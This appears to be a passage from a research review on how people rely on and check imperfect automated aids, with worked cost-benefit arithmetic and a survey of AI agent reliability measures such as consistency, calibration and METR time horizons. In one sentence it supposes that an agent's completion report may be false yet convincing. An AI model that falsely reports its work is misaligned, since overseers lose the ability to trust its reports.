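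The conclusion that false alarms reduced reliance is based on the comparison with the perfect aid, where the difference was significant even on trials with no failure and no alert. The experiment does not show that false alarms hurt tracking more than misses did, because the difference between 243 and 182 was not significant. It was also small, with eight students in each group, and Dixon and colleagues excluded one student from the group with misses for unusually poor tracking.

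Dixon and colleagues offered three explanations for the loss of reliance:

- **Interruption.** The group with false alarms heard 72 alerts, compared with 40 for the perfect aid and 8 for the aid with misses. However, the tracking measure covered only the time before an alert, so an alert could affect it only through the participant's expectations or through disruption carried over from earlier trials.
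- **Salience.** People notice a false alarm at once, but may learn of a miss late or never. False alarms could therefore damage their opinion of the whole device.
- **Preparation.** People might look at the gauge early so that they could judge the next alert quickly.

Dixon and colleagues doubted the last explanation because this group responded slowly, but it might have been even slower without preparing. The permitted range changed on every trial and nearly half the alerts were false, so it made sense to work out the range beforehand. If participants did so, they would have relied less on the system because they were checking its alerts, and they need not have distrusted its silence.

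Dixon and colleagues also cautioned that the results do not prove compliance and reliance are separate processes. A single level of trust could produce the same pattern if misses lowered it only a little and compliance changed only after a large drop.

### Aids that make both kinds of error

Aids that never miss are rare, so it matters whether the asymmetry also appears with aids that both miss and give false alarms. Wiczorek and colleagues tested this with 60 students who looked for the digit 3 in blurred images and saw a red or green cue before each one. Two groups had cues with the same positive predictive value (0.90) but different negative predictive values (0.75 or 0.95). The values were reversed for the other two groups. The researchers measured compliance and reliance by how far each cue changed the amount of evidence a person needed before answering "threat", compared with trials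 without cues.

Compliance with the red cue was the same whether the green cue was right 75 or 95 percent of the time. Reliance on the green cue, however, depended on the red cue's accuracy. Participants gave weight to green when red was right 95 percent of the time but none when red was right 75 percent of the time, although green was right 90 percent of the time in both groups.

*Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, 2014) reports the same asymmetry in response times and in the evidence people required, but not in their stated confidence. The two papers share their authors and type of task, and may describe the same experiment, so they should not count as two independent confirmations. Meyer's later position is that compliance and reliance are "separate, but related, forms of trust", which is weaker than full independence.

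### Results that point the other way

In the chemical-plant experiments, false alarms did not reduce reliance. Participants in the first experiment left nearly all green-light containers alone when the light was right at least 86 percent of the time, even in the group where 90 percent of alarms were false. In the second experiment, where participants could check, they checked practically no green lights when these were right 98 percent of the time. Manzey and colleagues concluded that compliance with alarms and reliance on green lights were largely independent, but called this part of their work exploratory. They had varied the share of faulty containers, and a higher share makes alarms right more often and green lights right less often, so both changed together.

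The second experiment did show that reliance is fragile. When the green light's accuracy fell from 98 to 93 percent, participants went from checking none of the green lights to checking about 40 percent. False alarms cannot explain this, because the red light was more accurate in the group that checked more. Participants checked most alarms, instead of acting on them directly, only when the red light's accuracy fell from 90 to 70 percent. Wiczorek and colleagues report a similar imbalance from a 2010 study by Gérard and Manzey, in which a few misses sharply reduced reliance but only a larger fall in positive predictive value reduced compliance.

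The imbalance may be smaller than it looks when a 5-point fall in the accuracy of green lights is compared with a 20-point fall for red lights. The share of green lights that were wrong rose from 2 to 7 percent, or 3.5 times, and the share of red lights that were wrong rose from 10 to 30 percent, or 3 times. If people notice how often they meet an error, the two changes are about equally large. The imbalance also depended on workload. With a third task to do, participants checked only about 9 percent of the green lights that were right 93 percent of the time.

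False alarms can even be preferable to misses. In the cockpit experiment described earlier, the alert made equal numbers of false alarms and misses. Wickens and Colcombe ran a second experiment in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* with an alert that made four false alarms for every miss. Silence was right more often with the new alert (0.82 instead of 0.71), while alerts were right only slightly less often (0.72 instead of 0.78). Pilots steered more accurately with it and were much better at telling conflicts from harmless traffic (a sensitivity of 3.38 instead of 1.89). They responded about a second later, but only when steering was easy.

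This agrees with Meyer's argument, since more reliable silence left pilots more attention for steering. The gain in sensitivity is harder to explain, because the alert itself had hardly improved. Part of the gain may come from comparing 12 pilots in one experiment with 12 others in another. Wickens and Colcombe suggested that the delay gave conflicts more time to develop and become obvious. They also warned that the benefit might not extend to alerts that are wrong more than half the time.

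Bartlett's doctoral thesis, *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), tested the claim that false alarms are worse than misses. McCarley, who co-wrote the 2006 report, supervised it. Participants screened simulated baggage with or without an aid that was right 95 percent of the time. The experiment separately varied whether the aid and the participant leaned towards false alarms or misses. False alarms did no more harm than misses. However, the aid made so few errors that participants had little chance to learn to distrust either output.

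### Why the results differ

The experiments with an aid that made many false alarms differed in several respects at once.

| Experiment | Cases with a signal | Alerts right | Silences or all-clears right | Could users check? | Did false alarms reduce reliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and colleagues | 50% | 56% | 100% | Yes, with effort | Yes |
| Wiczorek and colleagues | 50% | 75% | 90% | Yes, a 2-second view | Yes |
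| Manzey and colleagues, experiment 1 | 5% | 10% | 98% | No | No |
| Manzey and colleagues, experiment 2 | 5% | 10% | 98% | Yes, in 8 seconds | No |
| Wickens and Colcombe | 58% | 72% | 82% | Yes | No |

The base rate may matter most. When only 5 percent of containers are faulty, leaving a container alone is right 95 percent of the time even without a device, so participants could ignore green-light containers without trusting the green light. When a problem is present half the time, not acting requires trusting the device, so a loss of trust can change what people do. The laboratory results showing that false alarms undermine reliance come from such settings. In the field, where hazards are rare, people may keep relying on a device's silence simply because nothing is usually wrong.

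When hazards are rare, most alerts can be false, as in the first section's example, but misses hardly lower the negative predictive value. If a hazard is present in 1 case out of 100, a device that misses half of all hazards and never gives a false alarm is still correct in 99.5 percent of the cases where it stays silent. An experiment that gives people 32 misses and 32 false alarms can show how they respond to each kind of error, but real alarm systems seldom produce the two in equal numbers.

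Salience is a weaker explanation for the asymmetry than it first appears, because the asymmetry remained when Wiczorek and colleagues made misses as easy to discover as false alarms. They showed a visible cue on every trial and told participants after each one whether they had been right. Dixon and colleagues also gave feedback after every trial. People may still pay more attention to alerts than to all-clears when both are equally visible.

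Another possibility is that people fear missing a problem more than they fear acting needlessly, so any doubt about the device makes them stop relying on it when it raises no alarm. Wiczorek and Meyer tested this in 2016 in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, changing the story but keeping the task and rewards the same. They told some of the 72 students that they were screening for cancer with an alarm system, and others that they were sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid. Participants could look at an image again for a small penalty.

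Students whose aid was prone to false alarms often looked again after both alerts and all-clears when given the cancer story, but rarely after either when given the tissue story. This supports the idea that the asymmetry comes from how serious people think a miss would be. The evidence is weak, though, because the statistical test did not confirm that the type of aid changed which cue people rechecked, so the interpretation relies on the pattern of group averages. Even when alerts and all-clears were equally accurate, students rechecked all-clears more often, as one would expect if they were worried about misses.

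Ease of checking affects compliance more clearly than reliance. People checked alarms in the second chemical-plant experiment that they had ignored in the first. Easy checking also makes the harm from false alarms hard to compare with the harm from misses, because checking alerts protects accuracy but worsens performance on other work. A study that measures only the task with the alarm will find little harm from false alarms, while one that also measures the other task may find much more.

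### What is firm and what is not

The best-supported finding is that people comply less with alerts that are often wrong. They respond later, check first or ignore the alert, depending on whether they can check and how busy they are. There is also good evidence that misses make people watch the underlying evidence for themselves. Onnasch and colleagues tested four versions of an alarm that made only misses and caught between 69 and 94 percent of failures. All four improved performance on the monitoring task, but the least accurate one took more of its users' attention and harmed one of their other tasks. The opposite danger is that people watch too little when a system's silence is almost always right. In a study by Bailey and Scerbo that Onnasch and colleagues review, people with the most reliable system, which was right 99.7 percent of the time, were worse at catching its rare misses than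 people with less reliable systems.

Misses seem not to affect compliance, since Dixon and colleagues and Wiczorek and colleagues both found no effect. False alarms plausibly also reduce reliance when signals are common and people worry about missing them, but this is not a general rule. The broader claim that false alarms are worse than misses is weaker still.

The trust explanation is also unsettled. *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* reports a statistical analysis in which trust accounted for the effect of false alarms on compliance but not for the effect of misses on reliance. It concludes that compliance and reliance do not reflect two types of trust. People whose alarm has missed failures may watch a gauge simply because they have learned that it needs watching, even if they trust the alarm as much as before.

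## When is it worth checking what an automated aid says?

A person who receives an output from an imperfect aid can accept it, ignore it, or look at the underlying evidence first. The best choice depends on how likely the output is to be right, how much effort a check takes, and how bad a mistake would be. Schuler's dissertation turns this into a simple arithmetic rule, which Schuler credits to an unpublished 2024 working paper by Jessie Yang, the dissertation's supervisor. The rule gives a standard for judging whether the people in the experiments checked too much or too little.

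### Comparing the three choices

Let *p* be the probability that the output is right, which is the positive predictive value for an alert and the negative predictive value for silence. Let *c* be the loss from making a check, *L* the total loss from accepting a wrong output, and *G* the total loss from ignoring a right one. *L* and *G* include both any harm a mistake does and any benefit lost by not making the correct decision. If a correct decision earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 2, then *L* is 4.

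Assume for now that a check always reveals the truth. The average loss from each choice is then:

| Choice | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Accept the output unchecked | (1 − *p*)*L* |
| Ignore the output | *pG* |
| Check, then decide | *c* |

Checking is better than accepting when (1 − *p*)*L* is greater than *c*, so a person should accept an output unchecked only when *p* exceeds 1 − *c*/*L*. Checking is better than ignoring when *pG* is greater than *c*, so a person should ignore an output unchecked only when *p* is below *c*/*G*. Checking is the best choice when *p* is between these two bounds. In Schuler's example, *L* and *G* are equal and *c* is a quarter of either, so checking is worthwhile for alerts that are right between 25 and 75 percent of the time.

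As the loss from checking grows, the two bounds move closer together. If *L* and *G* are equal, they meet when that loss is half the loss from a mistake. Beyond that point checking is never worthwhile, and the threshold from the previous section applies. The user should accept the output if *p* exceeds *L* / (*L* + *G*) and otherwise ignore it.

### Why no single percentage works

Suppose a program warns a technician that a machine's pump is faulty. If the technician accepts a wrong warning, taking the pump apart wastes 100 minutes. Testing the pump first takes 8 minutes. Accepting warnings without testing saves time on average only if more than 92 percent of them are right, since 1 − 8/100 is 0.92.

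Suppose the same program monitors a pump whose removal stops a whole production line, so that acting on a wrong warning wastes 1,000 minutes. The test still takes 8 minutes, but the reliability above which it isn't worth running rises to 0.992. If the program is right 95 percent of the time, every warning about this pump is worth testing, while warnings in the earlier case can be accepted without a test.

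The bound also depends on how long the test takes. If the test took 30 minutes and a wrong warning wasted 100, the bound would be 0.70. A 70 percent rule for checking would therefore hold only where a check takes 30 percent of the time a mistake wastes. The better-known 70 percent figure is instead the reliability at which people start to perform better with an aid than without one.

Warnings and silence need separate reliability thresholds, even in the same job. Suppose acting on a false alarm wastes 100 minutes, missing a fault loses 900, and a test takes 8. The technician should accept a warning unchecked if it is right more than 92 percent of the time, but should accept silence unchecked only if it is right more than 99.1 percent of the time (1 − 8/900). The technician should ignore a warning without testing only if fewer than 0.9 percent of warnings are right, so a warning that is wrong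 97 times out of 100 would still be worth testing.

The rule assumes that the person knows *p*, which few users do when they start working with an aid. Checking is one way to learn it, so early checks can be worth more than the rule implies. The rule also leaves out that what a person gives up by checking can change from one minute to the next, because it includes whatever else they could have done with the time.

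### When the check itself misses errors

Checks are often imperfect. Suppose a check catches only a fraction *q* of wrong outputs and never leads the person to reject a right one. The average loss from checking becomes *c* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*L*, which combines the loss from the check itself with the loss from wrong outputs it misses. Checking is then better than accepting only when *q*(1 − *p*)*L* is greater than *c*, so the bound on *p* for accepting unchecked becomes 1 − *c*/(*qL*).

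If the technician's test catches only half of the wrong warnings, the bound falls from 0.92 to 0.84 (1 − 8/50). The table gives the average loss in minutes, assuming a wrong warning wastes 100 minutes and a test takes 8.

| Share of warnings that are right | Accept unchecked | Test that catches every error | Test that catches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5 | 8 | 10.5 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 8 | 13 |
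| 0.80 | 20 | 8 | 18 |

The weak test lowers the accuracy at which a technician should start accepting warnings unchecked, but it doesn't make the warnings any more accurate. When 90 percent of them are right, a technician with the weak test should stop testing and accept an average loss of 10 minutes, whereas one with the perfect test would keep testing and lose only 8.

A weak check also makes it harder to justify using a doubtful output. If ignoring a right warning also wastes 100 minutes, a perfect test is worthwhile for warnings that are right more than 8 percent of the time. With the test that catches half of errors, warnings must be right at least 39 percent of the time, because otherwise too many wrong ones get through.

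If *q* is small enough, the check is not worthwhile at any value of *p*. In this example, the threshold is 16 percent. If the check catches a smaller share of errors than that, either accepting or ignoring the warning is always better than checking. Rereading an agent's completion report may be this kind of check, since a false report can be just as convincing the second time.

### How often people check

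Schuler also pooled earlier experiments to find out how people's checking changes with an aid's accuracy. A search for work published between 1996 and mid-2021 returned 25,823 records, and 22 studies met the criteria. In every study, people worked with an imperfect diagnostic aid while doing at least one other task.

The analysis separated outputs that people followed without checking from those they checked, then fitted a line relating each behaviour to predictive value.

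| Behaviour | Slope | Articles | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following alerts unchecked | 0.74 | 12 | 93 |
| Checking alerts | −0.52 | 3 | 21 |
| Relying on silence unchecked | 0.89 | 9 | 82 |
| Checking after silence | −0.90 | 2 | 20 |

A slope of 0.74 means that when the share of alerts that are correct rises by 10 points, the share that people follow without checking rises by about 7.4 points, while the share they check falls by about 5 points. Following without checking becomes more common than checking when the predictive value rises above roughly 70 percent for alerts and 60 percent for silence.

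The evidence is too thin to conclude that people check when they should. Schuler takes it as a sign that they do that the crossing for alerts is close to Wickens and Dixon's 70 percent. But the checking lines come from only three articles for alerts and two for silence, and mostly from different experiments than the lines they cross, so the crossing points do not describe what any one group of people did. Checking seemed to respond more strongly to the accuracy of silence than to the accuracy of alerts, but this difference was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.08), and Schuler advises caution because of the small sample.

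Under the rule, the right point to stop checking depends on how burdensome a check is and how serious a mistake is, and these differed between experiments. A crossing at 70 percent could therefore reflect good judgement in one study and poor judgement in another, but the meta-analysis treated such differences between studies as random noise.

Some studies recorded only whether people's final answers agreed with the aid. In these studies, agreement with alerts rose with the alerts' accuracy, with a slope of 0.81, but Schuler warns that agreement may be a poor measure of dependence. Someone who checks every alert, and is always right after checking, will agree with 60 percent of alerts if 60 percent are right and with 90 percent if 90 percent are right. This person's agreement rises with accuracy even though they never rely on an alert without checking it.

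### Did the checks pay?

To judge whether people check too much, an experiment has to define what they lose by checking and by making mistakes. Schuler's experiment did this with 125 students who acted as drone operators. In each of 100 ten-second trials, they used a joystick to hold a drifting circle over a cross-hair, for up to 10 points, and had to report any person visible in four photographs, for up to 5 points. An aid announced whether the photographs showed a person. To look at the photographs themselves, participants had to leave the tracking display, and each switch took half a second.

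A correct answer about the photographs earned 5 points and a wrong answer earned nothing. On average, participants scored 3.97 fewer tracking points in trials where they checked. This is more than half of 5, so by the rule they should never have checked. They should have followed every alert if more than half of alerts were right, and ignored every alert otherwise. The table compares this strategy with what the five groups did in the first and last 25 trials.

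| Alerts right | Best choice | Followed unchecked | Ignored unchecked | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | Ignore | 26% → 6% | 8% → 36% | 66% → 59% |
| 33% | Ignore | 32% → 18% | 5% → 28% | 63% → 54% |
| 46% | Ignore | 15% → 29% | 0% → 5% | 85% → 65% |
| 57% | Follow | 30% → 53% | 5% → 7% | 65% → 40% |
| 67% | Follow | 34% → 54% | 2% → 2% | 65% → 44% |

Most groups moved towards the best choice, although nobody had told them how accurate the aid was. But in the last quarter they still checked 40 to 65 percent of alerts and 31 to 66 percent of silences, which were right at least 75 percent of the time. A need to learn about the aid cannot explain this checking, because participants received feedback on their accuracy after every trial whether they had checked or not.

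However, the number of points lost per check in this experiment is uncertain. The 3.97-point figure compares trials in which people chose to check with trials in which they chose not to. Participants tracked better as the session went on and also checked less, so practice probably accounts for part of the difference. But a correct report of a person earned half a point less for every second it took, so checking lost more points than the tracking loss alone suggests. If the true loss per check was below about 2.3 points, checking would have been worthwhile for the group whose alerts were right 46 percent of the time.

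The groups' total scores don't test the rule either. The two groups with the least accurate alerts scored highest, and Schuler suggests that they came closest to the best strategy. But these groups also had the fewest people to find, and only reports of a person carried the time penalty.

### The chemical plant, priced

The same arithmetic applies to Manzey and colleagues' simulated chemical plant. Participants ignored many alarms when they could not check them, but very few when they could. In the experiment with the longer, 14-second check, only 3 of 60 people ignored more than 80 percent of alarms. Manzey and colleagues say participants were "over-checking", because they kept inspecting containers even when most alarms were false.

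A correct decision about a container earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 2, so a mistake cost 4. The price of a check has to come from the chemical orders that participants processed at the same time, at 1.5 points each. There are two ways to estimate it:

- **From time.** Participants who could not check, and whose alarms were right half the time or less, completed about 75 orders in a 13-minute block. This is about 0.14 points per second, so an 8-second check would cost about 1.1 points.
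- **From lost orders.** Similar participants who could check completed about 14 fewer orders, worth 21 points, while making something like 40 checks. This comes to about half a point per check.

Checking was worthwhile for alarms that were right between roughly 30 and 70 percent of the time under the first estimate, and between about 13 and 87 percent under the second. Under both estimates, people whose alarms were right half the time gained by checking, and those whose alarms were right 30 percent of the time at least broke even. Over-checking is clear only in the group whose alarms were right 10 percent of the time, where a check saved 0.4 points on average but lost more than that.

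According to the time estimate, the longer check lost people 2 points, half as many as a mistake, so nobody should have used it. People still checked almost as often as before. Yet they completed about 59 orders, the same as participants in the first block with the 8-second check, so the extra seconds may have lost them little.

In a third task, taking time to check lost participants noticeably more points. Counting the points from all the other work, an 8-second check lost them at least 1.7 points, which narrowed the range where checking was worthwhile to alarms that were right about 42 to 58 percent of the time. Participants changed their behaviour in the direction the rule predicts, now following most alarms that were right 70 percent of the time and ignoring most that were right 10 percent of the time. But they still checked most alarms that were right 30 percent of the time, when ignoring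 them would have earned more points.

One of Manzey and colleagues' findings does not depend on the burden of checking. Ignoring an alarm that is right 10 percent of the time carries the same risk of a mistake as following one that is right 90 percent of the time, and in this experiment both mistakes lost participants the same number of points. Participants should therefore have checked both kinds of alarm equally often. Instead, they checked almost all of the alarms that were right 10 percent of the time, while the most common response to those that were right 90 percent of the time was to follow them without checking. They behaved as if missing a fault lost them more than the 4 points the experiment deducted.

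Manzey and colleagues suggest that the story of a chemical plant may have made a miss seem more serious, and that people may find a mistake easier to accept when they made it by following an aid than by ignoring one. Participants made their most accurate decisions with the least accurate alarms because they checked those alarms instead of trusting them. Their decisions were correct for about 98 percent of alarms when only 10 percent of the alarms were right, but for only about 82 percent when 70 percent were right.

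### When people are less accurate than the aid

A check in the chemical plant revealed the truth, but in many jobs a check is just the person's own judgement, which may be worse than the aid's. If checking also leads the person to reject a fraction *r* of right outputs, the rule needs the extra term *rpG*, and checking is worthwhile only when *q*(1 − *p*)*L* is greater than *c* + *rpG*.

Suppose an aid is right 93 percent of the time, a person is right 75 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. If the person checked every answer and always followed their own judgement, they would catch 75 percent of the aid's errors but reject 25 percent of its right answers. When the two disagree, the aid is right 82 percent of the time. If each mistake wastes 100 minutes, each check would save 5 minutes on average and lose 23, so checking would do harm even if it took no time.

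The person's judgement can still help if they combine it sensibly with the aid's. Researchers compare people's results with several models of how people might combine the two judgements, and Schuler describes five. The table applies these models to the same person and aid, under the signal-detection assumptions used earlier.

| How the person uses the aid | Accuracy together |
|---|---|
| Weighs both judgements by how sensitive each party is | 0.95 |
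| Averages the two judgements with equal weight | 0.94 |
| Always goes with the more accurate party, here the aid | 0.93 |
| Follows the aid on a random 93% of cases | 0.92 |
| Follows the aid on a random half of cases | 0.84 |

Always following the aid would thus give a result within 2 points of the best possible, while a person who follows it half the time loses more than half of the benefit. Bartlett tested people with an aid of this strength in three experiments and found a shortfall. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, which may describe the same work, reports the same shortfall and attributes it to strong disuse of the aid.

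People did about as well when the aid gave a plain yes or no as when it gave a graded judgement. In three further experiments, Bartlett presented the aid's judgement as raw signal levels, confidence ratings, likelihood ratios, verbal descriptions, or words combined with a spatial display, and performance remained highly inefficient in every format.

*Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) examines how people use automated aids inefficiently. Participants judged whether a signal was present from uncertain numerical readings, which were noisier for some groups than for others. The model that best fitted the results of both experiments assumes that people switch at random between two strategies. In one, they let the aid's answer shift how much evidence they require, but by too little. In the other, they defer to the aid. On this account, a person may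 give an aid too little weight on one case and defer to it on the next, regardless of whether the aid is likely to be right.

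## What is an agent's reliability when it differs by task and by run?

To know when to defer to an aid, a person has to know how likely it is to be right in each case. Most of the alarm experiments made this easy because the same process generated every case. A participant whose red light was right 70 percent of the time had no reason to trust one red light more than another.

A single percentage does not show how a language-model agent's reliability varies. The agent may succeed at nearly all tasks of one kind and fail at most of another, and its results also vary from run to run.

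### Two agents with the same percentage

Suppose a software team gives an agent 100 tasks, of which 70 are routine bug fixes and 30 are changes to an old billing system. The agent succeeds 95 percent of the time on the bug fixes and 20 percent of the time on the billing changes. On average it completes 66.5 bug fixes and 6 billing changes, or 72.5 percent of all tasks. That is above both estimates of the crossover point, 65 and 70 percent, but its success rate on the billing changes is far below both.

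Relying on the average also leads to poor decisions about checking. Suppose accepting a failed task wastes 100 minutes, and an 8-minute check always reveals a failure. Under the rule in the previous section, the team should accept work unchecked only if more than 92 percent of it is right. A team that knows only the 72.5 percent figure would check everything, which takes 800 minutes. A team that knows both rates would spend about 590 minutes, with 240 going to checks of the billing changes and about 350 lost to failed bug fixes. This assumes people can learn where the agent is weak.

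Differences of this size occur in practice. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the company's own estimates of how often its agents complete research tasks without help. The estimates are 79 percent for tasks that involve monitoring the training of a model, 35 percent for launching it, and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

Suppose a second agent succeeds 72.5 percent of the time at every task, whether a bug fix or a billing change. Its overall success rate is the same as the first agent's, but the two would differ greatly over repeated runs.

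| | Uneven agent (95% on 70 tasks, 20% on 30) | Even agent (72.5% on every task) |
|---|---|---|
| Success over all attempts | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| Tasks solved at least once in five runs | 90% | 99.8% |
| Tasks solved on all five runs | 54% | 20% |

The team can keep the uneven agent away from the billing system, but it can't avoid the even agent's failures this way, because that agent may fail at any task. However, the team can nearly always get a success from the even agent by running a task again, if someone can tell a success from a failure.

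A few runs are weak evidence of how consistent an agent is. If an agent succeeds at a task 55 percent of the time, about one in every 20 sets of five runs will be all successes. A user who sees five successes in a row therefore cannot rule out that the next attempt has only a 55 percent chance of success.

### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Princeton University, is the fullest attempt to measure such differences. The group took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and defined twelve measures for them. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the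 agent acts as an airline's customer-service representative and can change bookings and issue refunds. The group used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

Each agent attempted every task five times. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, made tools fail 20 percent of the time, or changed the format of the data the tools returned. After an agent finished a task, they also asked it to rate, from 0 to 100, its confidence that it had succeeded.

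| Dimension | What the measures capture | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar resources | Outcomes vary widely between runs, with little improvement over time |
| Robustness | Success under faults, changed formats or reworded instructions, relative to normal success | Most models cope well with faults and formats, but rewording still hurts some of them |
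| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, and whether it is higher for successes than for failures | The match has improved, but the ranking has not improved on GAIA |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breach is | Newer models break fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds are the most common breach |

Rabanser and colleagues define overall reliability as the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. They left safety out because the average would hide a rare but disastrous action. Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both.

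Outcome consistency is the measure that most closely reflects the difference between the two invented agents. If *p* is an agent's success rate on one task, the agent scores (2*p* − 1)² on that task, and its overall score is the average over tasks. A task that the agent always solves or never solves scores 1, and one it solves half the time scores 0. The uneven agent scores 0.68 and the even agent 0.20. With only five runs per task, the estimate tends to be too high, since a task with a true success rate of 50 percent would score 0.2 on average instead of 0. The real agents may therefore be less consistent than their published scores suggest.

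Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a problem, so their runs diverge more. Agents chose similar types of action from run to run but took them in a different order. The researchers turned off random sampling of the next piece of text where a model allowed it, but small differences in how servers carry out the computation still made runs diverge. Users who leave random sampling on may see more variation.

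An agent that fails every task is perfectly consistent, so a high consistency score does not mean an agent is good. Some models were more consistent on GAIA's hardest questions, probably because they consistently failed them.

Predictability matters most for deciding what to check, and it has two parts, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual success. If the uneven agent reported 72.5 percent confidence after every task, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its reports wouldn't help distinguish bug fixes from billing changes. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. Reporting 72.5 percent every time scores 0.5, the same as guessing. If the agent instead reported 95 percent on bug fixes and 20 percent on billing changes, it would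 still be perfectly calibrated, and its discrimination would rise to 0.90.

Recent models have improved at calibration, but their discrimination on GAIA has stagnated or fallen. On τ-bench, discrimination has generally improved, although from a low level. For most models on τ-bench, dropping the tasks with the lowest confidence raised accuracy no more than dropping tasks at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. These results come from 26 tasks, so one task changes a score by almost 4 percentage points.

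Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that a capable enough model will be reliable anyway. They accept this for a model that never fails, but current models are far from that, and two models with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. Their results partly support the objection, since safety and calibration improved with capability, but consistency and discrimination lagged. The study used only one harness (the software surrounding the model) per benchmark, and a different harness might produce different reliability profiles.

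### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes an agent by the length of the tasks it can complete. It estimates how long a human expert takes for each task in its suite. It then fits a curve for each agent that predicts the probability of success from that human time (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 percent chance of success, and the 80 percent horizon is defined in the same way.

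The curve has two parameters, the 50 percent horizon *T* and the steepness *s*. The probability of success on a task of length *t* is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*T*)^*s*). When *s* is small, this probability declines slowly as tasks get longer, so the 50 and 80 percent horizons are far apart.

On METR's first suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5 had horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, according to a forum post by tdko (2025). Each model's two horizons are enough to work out the rest of its curve.

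| Time a human expert needs | GPT-5 succeeds | Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% | 91% |
| 1 hour | 66% | 71% |
| 4 hours | 39% | 53% |

Opus 4.5's 50 percent horizon was twice as long as GPT-5's, but someone who needs an agent to succeed four times out of five could give it tasks only 2 minutes longer. Even the doubling is uncertain, because the 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50 percent horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, which includes GPT-5's figure.

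The 80 percent horizon also comes from a curve fitted to all the tasks, not from a separate measurement. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) explained that a curve with two parameters cannot fit easy and hard tasks independently. A model that improves on tasks it usually fails can therefore end up with a shorter 80 percent horizon, even if it does no worse on easy ones.

Horizons also depend on the tasks in the suite. When METR (2026) re-estimated the same models' horizons with a new suite and new testing software in January, GPT-5's rose by 55 percent and Opus 4.5's by 11 percent, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent. METR also warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable on the new suite.

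Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the systems. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

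The most important information a time horizon leaves out is the kind of task. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential gains on some capabilities but weaker results on tasks that need judgement. When models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff judged none of them useful.

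Results from everyday work are lower than extrapolations from the benchmark would suggest. OpenAI estimated that, between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate on its own research tasks rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for those that take four to eight hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that agents can complete, partly because benchmarks favour tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong. OpenAI's estimates are weaker evidence in that the company chose the tasks and judged the outcomes, but the tasks were work that somebody wanted done.

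### How errors add up over many steps

Longer tasks usually need more steps, and one wrong step can spoil the result. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), agents seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with single steps. The simplest model assumes that a task has *n* necessary steps and that each succeeds independently with probability *p*, so the whole task succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. *From Determinism to Delegation* (Alenezi, 2026), a position paper on software engineering, gives the example of 20 steps that each succeed 95 percent of the time. The whole task then succeeds about 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰).

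Independence is a poor assumption because steps in the same task share causes of failure. An agent that misreads the request will get many steps wrong together. Alenezi concludes that the formula gives an upper bound, since errors are often correlated and can cascade, but correlated errors usually make the true completion rate higher than the formula predicts. In an extreme case, an agent understands 95 percent of its tasks and gets every step of those right, but gets every step of the others wrong. Each step is then right 95 percent of the time, and the agent completes 95 percent of its tasks.

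A less extreme case gives a figure in between. Suppose steps succeed 99 percent of the time on half of the tasks and 91 percent of the time on the other half, which is still 95 percent on average. The agent completes 82 percent of the easier tasks and 15 percent of the harder ones, or 48 percent overall.

If 95 percent is the chance of getting a step right when all earlier steps were right, the formula is exact, not just an upper bound, even when errors cascade, because the task has already failed at the first fatal error. The formula is too optimistic if the 95 percent comes from short tasks and later steps in long tasks are harder.

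The time horizons allow a rough test of whether tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. If an agent had the same chance of a fatal error in every minute's worth of human work, its 50 percent horizon would be 3.1 times its 80 percent horizon. The ratio was 5.5 for GPT-5 and 10.7 for Opus 4.5. Large differences in difficulty could explain these higher ratios, although the shape of METR's curve also affects them.

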